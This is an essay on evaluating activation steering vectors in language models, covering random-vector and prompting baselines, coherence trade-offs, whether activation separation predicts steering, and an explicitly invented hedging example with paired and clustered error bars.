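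The steering vector's slope has to stand out from the spread of slopes across many random vectors, so one random vector is not enough. Their average is not enough either, because on multiple-choice questions some random vectors will have positive slopes and others negative ones, and the average can be close to zero even if each has a sizeable effect. If 99 random vectors have slopes with a standard deviation of 0.3, a slope of 0.2 is unremarkable, while 0.9 is very unlikely to be luck. If the steering vector ranks above all 19 random vectors, the p-value is 0.05, and if it ranks above all 99, the p-value is 0.01.

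The random vectors should go through the same selection as the steering vector. If the researcher picks the best multiplier for the steering vector, they should also pick the best multiplier for each random vector. The vectors built from shuffled labels, described earlier, are a stricter control because they lie along directions in which activations vary a lot.

Xu also subtracted the vector from prompts that naturally lead to analogies, which lowered the score for analogy quality from 3.22 to 2.41. A random disturbance might also lower analogy quality, but it would be unlikely to raise it when added to other prompts.

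### Prompting, fluency and unrelated tasks

The comparison should include a prompt that asks for the behaviour, because prompting is the simplest alternative to steering. In Xu's experiments, a prompt asking for an analogy beat the steering vector in all seven instruction-tuned models. On Gemma 2 9B, steering produced 55% as much improvement as the prompt. Xu notes that in Wu and colleagues' AxBench benchmark, prompting also beat every method that intervenes on activations.

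Bas and Novak found that how steering compares with prompting depends on the kind of behaviour. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and compared the scores with those from a prompt of the form "You are [persona description]", followed by the question.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
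| Persona types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They suggest that steering can strengthen a general tendency but can't supply the facts and vocabulary needed to imitate a particular person, which fits the table. However, the behaviour scores leave out most of the decline in reply quality. Averaged over all behaviours, steered replies scored 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, while prompted replies scored about 80 and 88. A lead of two or three points on the behaviour itself would not make up for that difference.

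A vector may still cause the behaviour even if a prompt works better. But there is less reason to use the vector as a tool, unless it adds to the prompt's effect or still works when the user gives a conflicting instruction. Both possibilities are easy to test with the same held-out questions.

Researchers should plot coherence and relevance separately from behaviour, at the same multipliers. Bas and Novak found that as the multiplier increased, behaviour scores typically rose, peaked and then fell, while coherence and relevance declined throughout. The best multiplier also varies between models. In Xu's study, the scores of the Gemma models peaked at a multiplier of 1 and collapsed from 1.5, while those of the Qwen models were still rising at 2. Testing both families only at 1.5 would have made the Gemma vectors look useless. Researchers should therefore use validation prompts to choose a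 multiplier for each model, with a minimum coherence score set in advance.

A judge's separate scores may not be fully independent. In Gemma 2 9B, steering raised the score for analogy quality from 2.74 to 3.53, but it also raised fluency from 3.96 to 4.31 and the score for answering the question from 3.93 to 4.23. Xu takes this as a sign that the vector affects the intended style without doing damage. However, the better analogies may have led the judge to give higher scores on the other two measures as well. Calculating roughly from the average scores, the improvement in analogy quality alone accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain. The people in Xu's study rated only the analogies, so their ratings can't show which explanation is right.

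Testing the vector on unrelated tasks shows whether it changes more than intended. Xu applied the vector to creative writing prompts, where it increased the use of analogies and lengthened replies from 49 to 57 tokens, with a fluency score of 4.28. This counts against the idea that the vector merely simplifies the text, but it also means that the vector adds analogies nobody asked for. A general knowledge test, like the one Hao and colleagues used, would show whether the vector also makes answers less accurate. Running the same test with the random vectors separates the harm done by adding any vector of that size from the harm specific to this direction.

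Published vectors may well look weaker under stricter tests. According to Bas and Novak, Pres and colleagues argued in 2024 that existing evaluations did not properly check consistency, size of effect and specificity, and found mean-difference steering less effective than earlier papers had reported.

### Does separation predict steering?

All these tests take many model runs, so it would be useful to predict their results from the activations used to construct the vector. Braun found two such predictors, d′ and the average cosine between the vector and the differences of the individual pairs, which Braun calls directional agreement. However, Bas and Novak's study of 50 behaviours found no meaningful relation between separation and steering.

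The two studies differ in almost every respect.

| | Braun | Bas and Novak |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviours | 36 multiple-choice datasets | 50 traits, personas, styles and public figures |
| Model and layer | Llama 2 7B Chat, layer 13 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 |
| Construction data | 250 pairs of questions with answers filled in | 5 positive and 5 negative instructions, each with 20 questions |
| Predictor | d′ and directional agreement | Raw difference between positives and negatives |
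| Outcome | Change in logit difference | Behaviour score of the steered replies |
| Result | Significant rank correlations | Pearson correlation of −0.045 (p = 0.756) |

With 50 behaviours, a correlation of −0.045 has a 95% interval of about −0.32 to 0.24. Bas and Novak's two measures are therefore unlikely to have a strong positive relation, but they could have a weak one.

It is also unclear what their predictor measured. They describe it in one place as the mean difference in activations between positive and negative examples, but in the list of statistical tests as the mean difference in "trait expression", which would be a difference in the judge's scores. If the second description is right, the result is not evidence about the geometry of activations.

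If the first description is right, the two results might differ, as suggested earlier, because Braun's d′ takes scatter into account and a raw distance does not. Braun's other measurements are evidence against this explanation. On the more steerable datasets, the activation differences of individual pairs were longer and also closer in length to the steering vector, so the vector must have been longer too. For example, if the differences average 10 units and are 1.5 times as long as the vector, the vector is 6.7 units long, but if they average 6 units and are 3 times as long, it is only 2 units long. The raw distance between the means equals the vector's length, so it should also have predicted steering on Braun's datasets.

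The length of the vector may even explain part of Braun's positive result. If every pair difference has the same length $L$, then

$$\lVert v\rVert = L \times (\text{average cosine between the differences and } v),$$

because $\lVert v\rVert^2$ is the average of the dot products between the differences and $v$. High directional agreement thus produces a longer vector. Braun used a multiplier of 1 without first scaling the vectors to equal length, so datasets with high agreement received a bigger push. With $L = 10$, an average cosine of 0.6 gives a vector three times as long as an average cosine of 0.2. A larger shift in the logit difference would follow even if the two directions were equally good.

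However, the vector's length can't easily explain the results for anti-steerable prompts. As long as the model responds linearly, a longer vector produces larger shifts but doesn't change their signs. Higher directional agreement and higher d′ both predicted a smaller share of prompts that moved the wrong way, so this result is the better evidence that the two measures capture something about the vector's direction.

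There are several other possible reasons for the disagreement, all of them conjectures:

- Bas and Novak used the level of the behaviour after steering instead of the change. A vector that raises a score from 70 to 85 would beat one that raises another behaviour from 5 to 60, although the second vector did far more.
- Their replies had an average coherence of 49.3, so many behaviour scores may reflect how badly the text had broken down. Braun's measure, which reads a single token at a moderate multiplier, largely avoids that problem.
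- Some of their behaviours may be easy to separate but impossible to steer towards. An instruction to be Marie Curie probably changes activations a great deal, yet adding the average change may not give the model the facts it needs. The public figures would then weaken any relation that holds for personality traits.

One experiment could test most of these explanations. It would use one model and a mix of both kinds of behaviour, compute raw distance, d′ and directional agreement for each behaviour, and scale all the vectors to equal length. It would then measure how much steering changes multiple-choice answers and written replies relative to the unsteered model, at multipliers that keep coherence above a fixed level. If d′ predicted the multiple-choice results but not the written ones, the type of test would be the likely cause. If it predicted both, the likely causes would be Bas and Novak's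 choice of predictor, their use of levels instead of changes, or the strength of their steering.

Until someone runs that experiment, d′ and directional agreement are reasonable ways to decide which multiple-choice behaviours to try first. For written replies, the evidence is too limited to justify dropping a behaviour whose positive and negative examples overlap, or skipping the steering test when the examples are well separated.

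## A complete evaluation with its uncertainty

Suppose a researcher wants a steering vector that makes a model hedge, so that it writes "the filter is probably blocked" instead of "the filter is blocked". This example and its numbers are invented. It runs from choosing the negative examples to reaching a verdict, and it includes error bars. Tan and colleagues suspect that earlier steering studies made over-optimistic claims because they lacked error bars.

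### The design

The researcher writes eight paraphrases, and a colleague who hasn't seen them writes four more. Each is a template with a gap for an instruction about tone, such as "Answer this question [gap]". Filling the gap with "and show how unsure you are" gives a positive prompt. The same positives go into three vectors, which differ only in their negatives:

- The opposite negatives fill the gap with "and sound completely certain".
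- The neutral negatives leave the gap empty.
- The unrelated negatives are paragraphs from recipes, with no question and no instruction.

The eight paraphrases are for construction, and the colleague's four are held out. There are 160 construction questions (a different 20 for each wording), 40 validation questions and 20 test questions. The validation questions appear only in the construction wordings, so the held-out wordings can't influence the choice of layer, token position or multiplier.

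For the steering test, the researcher leaves the gap empty, adds a vector, and asks the 20 test questions in the four held-out wordings, which gives 80 replies per vector. Another model scores each reply from 0 (certain) to 100 (heavily hedged), with no information about which vector produced it. The shift is the average steered score minus the average unsteered score on the same prompts.

### How each result changes the verdict

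| Test | Opposite | Neutral | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction prompts, d′ | 4.1 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| New questions in old wordings, d′ | 3.6 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| New questions in new wordings, d′ | 2.9 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Shift in behaviour score at equal length (random vectors: 1) | 14 | 13 | 2 |

The unrelated vector looks best by a wide margin on the construction prompts. Some of each score comes from fitting those particular prompts, and shuffling the labels would show how much.

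Switching to new questions in the old wordings lowers d′ by about an eighth for the opposite and neutral vectors, and by almost a quarter for the unrelated vector, which still has the highest d′. So far, each vector has been tested only against its own kind of negatives. A study that stopped here could truthfully report that the unrelated vector separates new hedging prompts from new recipes, but readers would probably take this as a claim about hedging.

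The new-wordings test uses the same pairs for all three vectors, each made up of a request for hedging and a request for certainty. The unrelated vector's d′ falls to 0.9. If the projections are normally distributed with equal variance, that corresponds to an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.98 for the opposite vector and 0.96 for the neutral one. The pairs slightly favour the opposite vector, since it was the only one built from requests for certainty.

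The drop for the unrelated vector could come from the new wordings or the new negatives. The researcher scores the vector on pairs that have the new negatives but use the eight old wordings, and its d′ is 1.1, so the new wordings account for only a little of the drop. The vector mostly captures the difference between a recipe and a question with an instruction, and both sides of the new pairs contain a question and an instruction.

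Some published contrasts are nearly this loose. To contrast formal with informal writing, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) in one case pairs "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" with a request to text a friend about the quarter. The medium and the recipient change along with the formality. However, the study tests its vectors on 50 separate prompts, which include new topics and genres.

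The unrelated vector shifts the behaviour score by 2 points in the steering test, where all vectors have the same length. The researcher also tests 19 random vectors of that length. Their shifts average 1 and range from −2 to 4, so a shift of 2 is unremarkable. The opposite and neutral vectors each shift the score more than any of the random vectors. The researcher drops the unrelated vector, although it ranked first on both of the easier tests.

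A hedging vector also needs testing on prompts where hedging would be a mistake, such as simple sums. Wang and colleagues used 100 prompts of this kind per behaviour, alongside 120 on which steering should have an effect.

### Comparing the opposite and neutral vectors

The opposite vector's average shift is one point larger than the neutral vector's. To check whether this difference is meaningful, the researcher compares the two vectors' shifts on each held-out wording.

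| Held-out wording | Opposite | Neutral | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 14 | +4 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 | −2 |
| 3 | 17 | 14 | +3 |
| 4 | 12 | 13 | −1 |
| Mean | 14 | 13 | +1 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 2.94, so their mean has a standard error of $2.94/\sqrt{4} = 1.47$. With four values there are three degrees of freedom, and the t distribution gives a multiplier of 3.18 instead of the usual 1.96. The 95% interval is $1 \pm 3.18 \times 1.47$, or about −3.7 to 5.7, which includes zero, so these results don't show which vector is better.

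Comparing within wordings helps because some wordings make the model easier to steer with either vector. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this kind of paired comparison whenever two models answer the same questions, and the argument applies equally to two vectors. If $\text{SE}_A$ and $\text{SE}_B$ are the standard errors of the two averages and $r$ is the correlation between their scores, then

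$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\text{SE}_B}.$$

Here the standard errors are 2.12 and 0.71, and the correlation is 0.94. Ignoring the correlation would give 2.24 instead of 1.47.

An inconclusive comparison doesn't show that the vectors are equally good. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measures how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour and reports two figures that make a null result more informative. The first is the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the 90% interval. Here the interval is −2.5 to 4.5, so the range is ±4.5 points. The second is the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time, which Kaplan puts at 2.8 standard errors. With only four wordings, the multiplier is closer to 4, so the smallest such difference is about 6 points.

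By the same reasoning, detecting a 3-point difference would take about ten held-out wordings, and a 1-point difference nearly 70. One point on a 100-point scale isn't worth writing 70 paraphrases to detect, so it makes more sense to choose between the vectors on other grounds, such as the coherence of the replies or the share of prompts that move the wrong way. The neutral vector also looks steadier across wordings (11 to 14, against 9 to 18), but four wordings are too few to establish that.

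Kaplan also runs a null test, in which the same model answers every question twice, so any difference between the two sets of answers is noise. On questions about self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95% interval excluded zero for 2 of 40 model versions, as expected by chance. The equivalent test here would run the opposite vector twice with fresh random sampling. If the two runs differ by a point, a one-point lead over the neutral vector is weak evidence of a real difference.

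### Why 80 replies are not 80 observations

A less careful analysis would treat the 80 differences between the two vectors' replies as independent. If their standard deviation is 6, the standard error would be $6/\sqrt{80} = 0.67$ and the 95% interval about −0.3 to 2.3. The comparison would still be undecided, but the researcher would wrongly rule out a difference of 4 points.

Twenty of the differences share each wording. If one wording happens to suit the opposite vector, it raises all 20 together. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, give the factor by which such grouping multiplies the variance of an average. For groups of equal size $M$ and a correlation of $\rho$ within groups, it is

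$$1 + (M-1)\rho.$$

With 20 differences per wording and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the sampling variance grows by a factor of $1 + 19 \times 0.2 = 4.8$. The 80 differences therefore give as much precision as $80/4.8$, or about 17, independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{4.8} = 2.19$, from 0.67 to 1.47.

Adding more questions can't make up for having too few wordings. With 1,000 questions in each of the same four wordings, the 4,000 differences would still give only as much information as about 20 independent ones. Using 16 wordings with five questions each keeps the total at 80 differences, but these are equivalent to about 44 independent ones. Many wordings were better for building the vector for the same reason.

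Language-model evaluations show the same effect. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without allowing for groups of related questions:

| Evaluation | What the questions in a group share | Ignoring groups | Allowing for groups | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage of text | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | The same maths problem, in different languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
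| RACE-H | A passage of text | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

MGSM is the closest to a paraphrase set, though it groups the versions of a single question together, whereas each group above contains different questions in the same form. It has 250 problems in ten versions each, so a ratio of 1.88 implies a correlation of about 0.28 within groups.

Grouping sometimes matters much less. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, resampled 200 groups of related comparisons instead of 1,200 individual comparisons. This widened the intervals by 11 to 27% and did not change the ranking of the models. The correlation of 0.2 should therefore be estimated from the data.

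Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, warns against ignoring wording but found that it had little effect on two benchmarks, which is some reason to worry less about it. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. On a safety benchmark, wording contributed less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of judge model contributed 43.8%.

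These results are a reason to try a second judge on some of the replies. They are a weaker reason to use fewer wordings, because Messing did not study steering. A judge that scores every reply ten points too high does not affect this comparison, since the ten points cancel when one vector's score is subtracted from the other's. The judge's inconsistency remains, but it was small in Kaplan's study, where the same model gave the same label to 98.5% of 600 replies when it scored them a second time.

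### Resampling wordings and questions

The interval from −3.7 to 5.7 allows for new wordings but treats the 20 test questions as fixed. To include both, write the difference between the two vectors in wording $p$ on question $q$ as

$$D_{pq} = \Delta + w_p + u_q + e_{pq},$$

where $\Delta$ is the true average difference, $w_p$ belongs to the wording, $u_q$ belongs to the question, and $e_{pq}$ is everything else. With $P$ wordings and $Q$ questions, the variance of the average is

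$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{Q} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{PQ}.$$

The t-interval omits the middle variance term because all four wordings use the same 20 questions, so a question that favours one vector raises all four differences equally. If $u_q$ has a standard deviation of 4 points, the omitted term is $4^2/20 = 0.8$, and including it raises the standard error from 1.47 to 1.72.

Whether to include that term depends on the claim. *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The two need different intervals, and predicting how a vector will behave on users' questions requires the wider one.

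The bootstrap is a way to estimate both kinds of error without a formula. It draws new datasets at random from the old one, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, describes a version for data arranged in rows and columns, such as customers and films. Here the wordings are the rows and the questions are the columns:

1. Draw four wordings at random with replacement, so that some may appear twice and others not at all.
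2. Draw 20 questions in the same way.
3. Take the difference between the vectors for every combination of a drawn wording and a drawn question, and average them.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Owen shows that resampling individual observations instead can be seriously misleading because it breaks up the groups. No bootstrap is exact for data with this structure, but on large tables Owen's method slightly overestimates the uncertainty.

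With four wordings it can err the other way. Resampling only the differences +4, −2, +3 and −1 gives a 95% interval of −1.5 to 3.5, about half as wide as the t-interval. Drawing questions too would widen it somewhat, but the bootstrap can't produce a wording more extreme than the four it has. Miller's formula for clustered standard errors has the same weakness. For the difference between two vectors it is

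$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c}(d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2},$$

where $d_i$ is one of the $n$ differences, $\bar d$ is their average and $c$ runs over the wordings. It gives 1.27, and with the usual multiplier of 1.96 the interval is again −1.5 to 3.5. The version that economists use most, according to MacKinnon and colleagues, includes a correction that here multiplies the variance by 4/3 and brings the standard error back to 1.47. With MGSM's 250 groups, the correction would make almost no difference.

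Even 1.47 is a rough estimate, because the standard deviation of 2.94 comes from four numbers and has its own 95% interval of about 1.7 to 11. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) reports the same problem in simulations of a study with three phrasings of a judge's instructions. The true variance from phrasing was about 0.18, and the estimates also had a standard deviation of 0.18, so a single study could easily estimate almost no variance or twice the true value.

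The t-interval allows for this uncertainty if the differences between wordings are roughly normal. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) warns that the interval can still be unreliable when groups are few or very unlike one another. Having equal groups of 20 helps a little. With four wordings, it is best to print all four differences beside the interval, so readers can see that it is based on only four values.

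What you resample can change a published conclusion. In robotics experiments by Li and colleagues, a stronger version of OpenVLA proposed actions under three paraphrases of an instruction. Choosing the most central action raised the success rate by 3.6 points over using a single paraphrase. The interval was 0.4 to 7.2 when only trials were resampled, but −1.2 to 8.4, which includes zero, when whole tasks were resampled as well. The main effects in the study were much larger and kept their sign.

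Comparing more than two vectors creates more chances of a lucky result. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, corrects for this across every pair of systems and can resample whole groups. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) instead fits one mixed-effects model, which estimates both the variation between groups and the differences between systems. That model assumes the same amount of variation for all groups, an assumption Miller's formula doesn't need.

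### What to report

A report on the hedging vector should include:

- **Prompts:** all 12 paraphrases, all 220 questions and all three sets of negatives, in full.
- **Division:** which wordings and questions served for construction, validation and testing, and who wrote the held-out wordings.
- **Settings:** the layer, token position and multiplier, every alternative tried, and the validation scores that decided between them.
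- **Vector length:** each vector's length before rescaling, and the common length used in the steering test.
- **Results at each rung of the ladder of tests:** d′ and the steering shift for old and new wordings, with the numbers of wordings and questions, the four separate differences and the interval. A ratio can summarise how well an effect carries over, as in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which divides the average steering effect in four other languages by the effect in English. The two effects belong beside it.
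- **Controls:** the unsteered scores, all 19 random vectors, the shuffled labels, the repeated run, and the questions on which the model should not hedge.
- **Failures:** the unrelated vector and its d′ of 6.5, the share of prompts that moved the wrong way, incoherent replies, and any replies that the judge could not score.
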